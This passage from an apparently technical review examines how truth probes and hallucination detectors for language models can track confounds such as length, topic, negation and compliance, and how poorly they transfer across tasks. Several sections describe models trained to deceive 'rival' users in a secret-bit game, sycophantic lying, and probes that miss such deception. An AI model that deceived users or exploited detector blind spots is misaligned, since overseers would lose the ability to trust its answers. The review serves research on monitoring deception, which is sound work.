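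On Mistral, only semantic entropy did better than average length. On Llama, average length beat eRank but not the other three detectors. The study's claim that length often matches or exceeds more elaborate methods therefore fits the Mistral results better.

Some detectors looked much better in earlier evaluations because the labels depended on length. Many studies score an answer with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference, and label the answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. Suppose a correct answer has $n$ words and contains a two-word reference. Its precision is $2/n$ and its recall is 1, so its score is $4/(n+2)$, and any such answer longer than 11 words is labelled wrong. On one dataset, replacing ROUGE-L with the language model's judgements lowered Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral from 0.873 to 0.669.

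Wrong answers still tended to be longer under the better labels. Any good error detector will therefore correlate with length to some extent, so a correlation alone doesn't show that the detector relies on length. Comparing answers of similar length is a better check. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, 80 of them correct, and 100 long ones, 40 of them correct. A detector that only distinguishes long from short has an AUROC of 0.71 on all 200 answers but 0.5 within each group.

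Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used partial correlation for the same purpose. They studied first-token confidence, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one way to begin the answer. This is an output score rather than a component, but the method applies to either. If $c$ is the score, $\ell$ the length and $y$ correctness, the partial correlation is

$$r_{c\ell\cdot y} = \frac{r_{c\ell} - r_{cy}\,r_{\ell y}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cy}^2)(1-r_{\ell y}^2)}}$$

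If confidence correlates with correctness at 0.5 and length correlates with correctness at −0.3, we would expect correctness alone to produce a correlation of −0.15 between confidence and length. The numerator of the partial correlation subtracts this amount. A score that actually measured length would keep a strong partial correlation with length, because it would still vary with length among the correct answers.

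For Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA dataset, the correlation between first-token confidence and length went from −0.16 to −0.02 after this correction. On TriviaQA it went only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some sensitivity to length remains, though −0.18 corresponds to only about 3 per cent of the variance. Length clearly isn't the main thing first-token confidence measures. But Gabriel and Wang don't expect first-token confidence to detect falsehoods that the model generates with high probability, so its weak correlation with length doesn't make it a measure of truth.

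### Wording and topic

Tests on negated sentences were one of the earliest demonstrations that truth probes can track something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier neural-network probe on LLaMA-30B. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on scientific facts. Depending on the layer, its accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on affirmative facts but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored 17 to 19 per cent on the negated facts, so the probes were partly sensitive to it. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

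Dropping the labels didn't help. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ without saying which is true. It minimises the average of

$$(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-))^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $p$ is the probe's output. The loss is zero if the probe outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, whatever the facts are. That is nearly what happened at one layer, where the probe's average outputs were 0.990 and 0.012 and its accuracy was 57 per cent. Many other properties also satisfy the consistency condition. For instance, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, is always 1.

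Bürger and colleagues found that a direction fitted only to affirmative statements mixes a general truth signal with one that depends on negation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the claim with any "not" removed is true and −2 if it is false. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so the difference of means points along (1, 2). A true negated statement lies at (1, −2) and scores −3 along that direction, while a false one lies at (−1, 2) and scores 3, so the direction classifies every negated statement wrongly even though it classifies every affirmative one correctly.

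With equal numbers of both kinds, the second coordinate cancels and the difference of means points along (1, 0). Bürger and colleagues report in *Truth is Universal* that a classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also worked on statements joined by "and", and worked less well on those joined by "or".

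Probes can also fail when the format changes. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes fitted to statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Ending each prompt with a fixed phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved the results considerably.

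Topic affects scores that nobody trained on labels, too. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three statistics of Llama-3.1-8B's internal states. The hidden score measures the volume that the token activations span, per token. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. Yeats and colleagues fed the model correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, then altered the answers in various ways. These are the AUROCs at the best layer for the most severe alterations:

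| Statistic | Wrong answer, multiplication only | Wrong answer, all topics | Irrelevant answer | Repeated, contradictory answer | Answer cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Pooling the topics removed most of the ability to detect wrong answers because the statistics varied more between topics than between right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of $k$ topics don't overlap, and within each topic every wrong answer scores above every right one. When a wrong answer and a right answer come from different topics, their order depends only on the topics, so the wrong answer scores higher half the time. The pooled AUROC is then $(k+1)/(2k)$, or 0.67 for three topics, even though it is 1 within each topic.

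Pooling topics that differ in difficulty can also make a detector look better, as it probably did for some of the medical models described earlier.

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different statistics respond to different kinds of hallucination. Length may explain the last two columns of the table just as well. The repeated answers were longer and the truncated ones shorter, and statistics that scored one kind as hallucinated tended to score the other as normal. The attention score should fall with length whether or not the text is hallucinated, since tokens late in a long text divide their attention among more tokens.

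The correction for topic compares each answer with six copies in which the number has been changed by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5. It computes the statistic for each copy, subtracts the copies' average from the original's value, and divides the result by the copies' standard deviation. The topic, question and most of the wording are the same in all the copies, so their effects largely cancel. For the smallest errors, the hidden score's AUROC over all topics rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires knowing which tokens hold the answer and what a reasonable alternative would look like, which is easy for numbers and harder for explanations.

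### Recall, confidence and plausibility

Some confounds concern how the model arrived at its answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. But recall can also produce a wrong answer, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between the two.

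Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by intervention. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. They then trained and tested detectors on balanced sets of correct answers and one kind of error:

| Detector | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
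|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views do nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors, even though they contain no information from the model. A probe could therefore get much of its accuracy from whether the subject is famous.

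Even the AUROC of 0.69 may not reflect truth detection. Associated errors all had an above-average change in output by definition, while correct answers lay on both sides of the average. If half of the correct answers fall below the average and the other half resemble the associated errors, a probe that measured only the strength of the association would reach an AUROC of 0.75. The same selection makes unassociated errors easier to detect. A fairer test would match correct and incorrect answers on the strength of the association.

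The model's own judgement of its answer is a related confound. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, and the difference persisted after controls for likelihood and length. These directions seem to track how the model would judge an answer if asked. That judgement usually matches the answer's correctness, so ordinary data doesn't separate the two.

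Truth probes may also respond to how plausible a false claim is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and applied truth probes to false claims the figures would have believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, these claims scored 0.43 in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on the characters. Fine-tuning had raised the score by only 0.05, so most of it did not come from the role. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

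They also compared these claims with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so they differ only in whether the figure would endorse them. The direction separating the two kinds was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is good evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect what the figure would say, but general plausibility could still explain the high scores.

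### Compliance with instructions

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on data where truth and a suspected confound point in opposite directions. Their models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and gave false answers in character. The probes' task was to recognise these as false by the standards of the model's default assistant.

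At first, the true answers came from a neutral prompt and the false ones from a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers under the character's prompt. They also built three further tests:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more probable than the true one.
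- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief but needn't express it.
- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

A probe that reads only truth should have an AUROC near 1 on each test, and one that reads only the confound should be near 0. These are some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

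| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
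| Statements plus forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The "Did you lie?" probe seemed to work until it was tested on both answers under the same prompt, where it scored well below chance. The probe for plain statements did well on likelihood, which counts against the idea that such probes mainly detect probable text. Its failure on compliance is more surprising, because its training data contained no instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest leads them to represent dishonesty and disobedience in similar ways. If so, a set of plain statements can't separate the two, even though the statements themselves don't contain the confound.

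The last row is their own probe. They added training questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. In these examples, the false answer followed the instruction and was more than 99 per cent likely, so the probe could not use compliance or likelihood in place of truth. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because none of them appeared in training, although compliance and truth conflict there too.

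Some confounds evidently remain unidentified. On Gemma-4-31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu's secret-bit game is an extreme case of this ambiguity. The task requires the model to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. The model answers with a letter, and the code that assigns letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter alone carries no information about the bit.

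On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer, both fitted on ally trials, use identical activations and labels, so they are the same probe. Testing on more ally trials cannot show whether it measures truth or the prescribed answer.

The two readings make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let $S_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $S_0$ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a detector of truth, the probe has an AUROC of

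$$A_{\mathrm{truth}} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so for the prescribed answer the two classes trade places:

$$A_{\mathrm{prescribed}} = P(S_0 > S_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_0 = S_1)$$

The probabilities of the three possible outcomes ($S_1 > S_0$, $S_0 > S_1$ and a tie) add up to 1, and so do the two AUROCs. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any probe and any model.

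The AUROC of 0.006 reported earlier, from a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive every rival, is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. It does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probe that reached 1.000 after fitting on both kinds of trial can't just be computing a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. If the true bit, the prescribed answer and the role are each coded as 1 or −1, the true bit is the product of the other two, and no weighted sum can reproduce that product.

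A probe fitted on ally trials doesn't always track the prescribed answer. In two models that learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, probes fitted on ally trials predicted the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training data are consistent with a probe for either the truth or the prescribed answer, and which one the probe tracks better on new data depends on the model.

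What a probe tracks can even depend on the prompt used to fit it. Jayabahu gave an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each instruction. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Much of the apparent reversal in the model's representation of truth under some instructions came from refitting the probe. A single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same rival trials.

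The main limitation is that even a perfect probe may be reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just reading a copied token. But no model in this version learned to deceive reliably, and the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374 in one run on Gemma, far above 0.006.

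### Why an intervention doesn't remove a confound

A component that has a causal effect on truthful output can still be tracking a confound such as confidence or compliance, because these also affect what a model says. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which Gemma models answered a question, reported their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, and steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the models declined to answer.

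Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and is unsure about 10 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Steering a confidence component makes it decline to answer those 25 questions. Its wrong answers fall from 30 to 15, so the component passes a causal test for reducing falsehoods. But the component does not separate the 60 remaining correct answers from the 15 remaining wrong ones, and those confident errors are the ones a user is least likely to notice. The hallucination neurons that changed compliance, and the direction for likely text that changed verdicts of true and false, can also pass a causal test without tracking truth.

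Ranking directions by their effect on the model's answers may even favour the confound. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, using trials where the true bit was 1. The probe direction fitted on both ally and rival trials predicted the truth better than the one fitted on ally trials, but steering with it moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.93 for the ally-fitted direction.

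Steering the trained deceiver described earlier along the better truth direction had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a vector more than twice as long as the typical residual stream vector did raise the share of truthful answers to 0.57 when the bit was 1. But the same vector was added on every trial, so it may only have made the model more likely to answer 1.

Yetman argues that a test of what a state represents should check whether altering the state changes behaviour in a way that fits its supposed content. The arithmetic questions with brackets would allow this check. Pushing along a truth direction should make "(13)" more likely, while pushing along a compliance direction should favour "[11]". On ordinary questions, where the correct answer also follows the instructions, both pushes would favour the same answer.

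### Designs that separate truth from its companions

The easiest safeguard is to test a baseline that uses only the confound. For unassociated errors in LLaMA-3-8B, page views alone score 0.87 and the probe scores 0.93, so the probe should be compared with 0.87 rather than with the chance level of 0.5. Researchers can also put the confound and the component into one classifier and measure how much the component adds. Gabriel and Wang combined two output scores this way and found that adding agreement between sampled answers to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

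Stratifying, or comparing only examples with similar values of the confound, works when the confound is easy to measure, but it needs a lot of data. Five length bands and three topics make 15 groups, so 1,500 answers average 100 per group, and some groups may contain hardly any wrong answers.

Matched pairs control for everything the two members share, including properties nobody thought to measure. A true and a false answer to the same question under the same prompt have the same topic, and careful editing can give them the same length. But matched pairs can't control for a property that always differs when truth does. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt shows both the strength and the limit of this method. The change of prompts in the character test barely affected it, but it scored 0.032 on compliance.

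For those properties, researchers have to include examples where the truth label and the property's label differ, as Bürger and colleagues did with negation, von Klinski and colleagues with compliance, and Jayabahu with rival trials. They have to identify each confound in advance, and each one doubles the number of combinations, so crossing truth with likelihood, persona belief and compliance gives 16 kinds of example. They may also need examples of the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. Jayabahu's method needs rival trials in which the true answer is known, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have none.

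## Do components chosen on one task work on another?

Someone with no examples of the behaviour they want to detect has to fit a detector on other data. The detector may then fail on the target behaviour, either because of a confound in that data or because the model represents truth differently across tasks. Researchers disagree about how common such differences are.

### Probes that fail on new tasks

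Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained one probe on each of seven question sets covering factual recall, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics. The probes used a model's activations at the end of its answer to predict whether another language model judged the answer correct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes for the factual recall sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on one another's questions, but in most other pairings of training and test sets, the probes lost much of their accuracy.

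Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the angles between the probes. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer across pairs was 0.59. With an L1 penalty, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their non-zero dimensions.

Neither result is strong evidence that the model has separate truth directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so two directions with a cosine of 0.4 are clearly related. Disjoint L1 selections are also to be expected if many dimensions carry the same signal, as seemed to be the case in the replication of the hallucination-neuron study.

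The tests on unseen tasks are more convincing. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A weighted sum of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, even with weights fitted on the seventh task, as did a set of 16 small neural networks. With the usual cut-off, probes trained on the other tasks accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of trials. A more cautious calibration method reduced the average to 9 per cent, but the probes then accepted only 24 per cent of right answers.

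Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also report nearly perpendicular directions, but their results show why the angle is a poor explanation. Each direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, and they used it to choose among multiple-choice options. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for general science and biology questions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet the science direction raised biology accuracy by 20.4 points over picking the most probable option, while biology's own direction gave no gain. The biology direction was fitted on at most 30 examples, so it may have been mostly sampling error, which would give it a low cosine with any other direction.

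The same science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural ending for a passage. Poor transfer explains only part of the drop, because directions fitted to HellaSwag also did worse than the baseline in two of the three models.

### Transfer breaks down as tasks get harder

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) keeps the subject fixed and varies the difficulty. Its simplest statements place one city in a country. Harder ones add a negation, join two facts with "and", or make a claim about a list of five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A separate series uses equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

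At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for single facts worked well on negations and conjunctions but poorly on the five-city lists. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. This may be because a model can judge a two-city list by checking each city, without counting. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on three operations, while one trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the simpler factual statements. Probes therefore transferred better between unrelated subjects than to a harder version of the same subject.

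Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe for single facts was nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers it worked on both. Sturgeon and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B, where a probe trained on plain text and applied to chat prompts had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. A study of a single layer could therefore find either that a probe transfers or that it doesn't.

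Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer, and they did not test whether the model itself could judge them. When the prompt asked whether an equation was correct, even the probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on them. There was little information about truth to transfer, perhaps because the model couldn't do the arithmetic.

### Probes that succeed, by a lower standard

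*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reaches the much more favourable conclusion that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Besides the tests on "and" and "or" described earlier, it tested on each of six topics whether probes trained on affirmative statements still worked on negated ones. They worked on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

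Probes trained on simple statements also worked on MMLU and TriviaQA questions. On MMLU, they generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. For TriviaQA, the study sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3 per cent of them were correct. One probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. This means the probe accepted 93 per cent of the right answers but rejected only about 35 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore transferred to TriviaQA, but not well enough to filter answers reliably.

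The two studies judge transfer by different standards. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, whereas Azizian and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on the target task. If a task's own probe scores 0.85 and one trained on another task scores 0.65, the result is a success by the first standard and a loss of 0.20 by the second. The studies also trained their probes on different labels, one on the truth of statements and the other on the correctness of the model's own answers.

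### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by testing many kinds of truth in one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** statements that follow by inference.
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
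- **Ethical:** whether a described action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then was given the question again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. Switching to the expert's answer counted as a lie. The honest examples had the same question and biography, but the expert favoured the model's original answer.

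In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data, but they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though the separate probes don't find it.

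For the inverted set, this conclusion depends on an odd use of the word "truth". A probe that measured only whether statements are true should score near 0 there, because the labels are reversed. The joint probe has to rank true statements as honest when the prompt calls for a fact and as dishonest when it calls for a liar's answer, so it can't be measuring the truth of the statement alone. Compliance with the prompt would fit both cases, but it wouldn't explain the probe's success on sycophancy.

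Part of the sycophancy gap arises after pretraining. Probes for the truth types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, a similar change appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights.

### A cosine that accounts for variance

Ying and colleagues also explain why ordinary cosines are misleading. Let $w_A$ be the probe trained on task A, $w_B$ the probe trained on task B, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations on task B. Their covariance-weighted measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, is

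$$\mathrm{Cos}_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. But if the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.01, the weighted cosine is (4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09), or about 0.96. The probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they rank examples in almost the same order.

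Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted a probe's AUROC on the other dataset with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. For example, probes for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero but transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. This undermines the geometric argument for separate truth directions, but not the evidence from observed failures of transfer.

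The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on task B, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Probe B classifies task B almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate with B's must classify it well too. This makes an $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. The measure requires a probe already trained on task B, so it can't predict transfer to a task without labels.

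### Does joint training find a shared direction or add up separate ones?

A probe that works on every task may combine directions that the tasks don't share. For example, seven tasks could each have their own coordinate, which averages 1 for that task's true examples, −1 for its false ones, and 0 for examples from other tasks. Every coordinate also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe that uses only one task's coordinate is then at chance on the other six tasks. But the sum of all seven coordinates has an AUROC above 0.99 on every task, because true and false examples are 2 apart on average and the summed noise has a standard deviation of only 0.53. The sum of six coordinates is at chance on the seventh task.

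This would explain both sets of results. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as each task's own probe, and that adding the separate probes together worked about as well. Joint training helps when the training data include the target task, so it doesn't help detect a new kind of deception.

The model in Ying and colleagues' study probably isn't this extreme. If each task had only one private coordinate, only one direction could work on every task, because once it was removed, any remaining direction that helped on one task would hurt on another. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each worked well across tasks. Each task might have several private directions, or the tasks might really share some. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth suggests that they share directions, but the evidence is weaker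 for sycophancy.

### Steering with general and specific directions

To test which directions the model uses, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained probes and projected out their directions, as in the amnesic probing experiments. They first extracted a general direction from all the training data, which for this experiment excluded the inverted set. After removing it, they extracted 14 directions specific to single datasets. They then steered Llama-8B at layer 15 on 1,024 questions from SimpleQA. Each question had a correct answer $a^+$ and a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name. The outcome was the change in

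$$\mathrm{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, a correct answer that was ten times as likely as the wrong one would become about 10.5 times as likely in the first case and 9.3 times in the second. The largest changes, about +0.10 and −0.11, came on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer. Steering had almost no effect where the model preferred the wrong one. The directions changed confidence far more than answers. The study describes no comparison with random directions.

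Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Their experiment can't support this directly, because they removed the general direction before fitting the 14 specific ones. All 14 are therefore perpendicular to the general direction, so it can't be their sum. It would be better to test this by steering along each dataset's direction, fitted without first removing the general one.

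They also point out that SimpleQA contains only factual questions, which match most of the specific training sets. This seems the better explanation, because the sycophancy direction hurt even more than the general direction, which mixes factual and sycophantic data. If the general direction reduced sycophancy while slightly hurting factual recall, this experiment would detect only the harm. The experiment shows that one general direction failed on one kind of question in one model, which is weak support for the study's conclusion that general directions suit monitoring and specific ones suit steering.

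### Transfer between related models

Components chosen in one model can also work in another. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ranks attention heads by "Truth Score" in language models and in the image-and-text models built from them. The score is a probe's accuracy at distinguishing answers supported by a supplied text or image from hallucinated ones.

| Models compared | Correlation of heads' Truth Scores |
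|---|---|
| Same family, same or matching data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its descendants, different data | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B (unrelated), different data | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The high correlations make sense because further training barely changed the heads' weights. The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the fifth head in one model to match the fifth head in an independently trained one. Two unrelated models could have the same number of truthful heads and still show no correlation.

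Choi and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by $1 + \lambda S$, where $S$ is its normalised Truth Score from the original language model. On questions about which objects appear in an image, accuracy rose from 87.7 to 88.3 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT and from 85.1 to 87.3 in Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, but fell from 86.9 to 86.7 in LLaVA-1.5. Random multipliers lowered accuracy in both models where they tried them. But the random multipliers ranged from 0 to 2, while the real ones stayed between 1 and 1.3, so the control changed the heads' outputs much more than the method did. Shuffling the real scores among the heads would be a fairer control.

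A larger gain on HaluEval, a test of recognising hallucinated answers, is hard to interpret because accuracy stayed below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Scores from the base model raised Vicuna's accuracy from 38.9 to 48.5 per cent. Choi and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen for following a supplied text help on TruthfulQA, which supplies no text. The ranking transferred less well between tasks than between models. Truthfulness in LLaMA2-7B-Chat rose from 56.4 to 56.9 per cent with the base model's scores and fell to 55.4 with the model's own.

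A signal can transfer between models without affecting them much. Usama and Chang's correctness probes beat the majority-class rate in 78 of 91 pairs of models, but removing the directions the probes used changed few predictions.

### Does passing a causal test on one task predict success on another?

The evidence so far suggests that components chosen on one task work only weakly on another. A direct study would measure the effects of many components on two tasks, then check whether effects on the first predict effects on the second better than probe accuracy does. Nobody appears to have done this for truth detection.

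A few cases suggest that effects carry over between topics more readily than between behaviours. The direction that Marks and Tegmark found with statements about cities also changed verdicts on Spanish translations, and intervening on the heads that Campbell and colleagues found with scientific facts reduced instructed lying about companies and inventions. But the 13 heads that Pandey zeroed in Gemma-2-2B passed the causal test only for sycophancy, although they ranked near the top for both sycophancy and isolated statements. ITI's truthful direction made Gemma-3's answers more accurate without making the model less sycophantic.

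The closest systematic test is of a different behaviour, whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint in the question. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and steered the models to mention the hint. They tested each steering vector in every other setting, and compared its effect there with its effect in the setting where they had built it and with the effect of the new setting's own vector.

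| The effect in the new setting correlates with | Across four kinds of hint | Across three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| the vector's effect where it was built | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| the effect of the new setting's own vector | 0.87 | 0.97 |

A vector's success in its original setting barely predicted whether it would work in a new one. That depended on whether steering worked at all in the new setting. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from two datasets where steering had little effect still worked somewhat on a third, so failing a causal test on one dataset didn't rule a vector out for another.

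The second row overstates the contrast because both effects were measured on the same test questions and so share noise. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. The first row is based on only 36 and 18 pairs of settings, most with effects close to zero, so it can't exclude a moderate relationship. Nguyen and colleagues also used a different layer for each vector, which mixes differences between layers with differences between settings.

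*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found that directions that influence whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training partly transfer between tasks. A direction fitted on questions about materials also affected answers to questions about colours, and its effect exceeded that of the strongest matched control by 0.199 (interval 0.119 to 0.271). On both tasks, a direction fitted on the task itself had a substantially larger effect than one fitted on the other task.

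## How can causal evidence enter the selection itself?

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose components by correlation and tested their effects afterwards. They can instead rank components by effect from the start, either measuring the effects through interventions or estimating them with less compute. This avoids spending effort on components that don't affect the model's output, but a component with a large effect on correct answers may still play no role in representing truth.

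### Ranking heads by the words they promote

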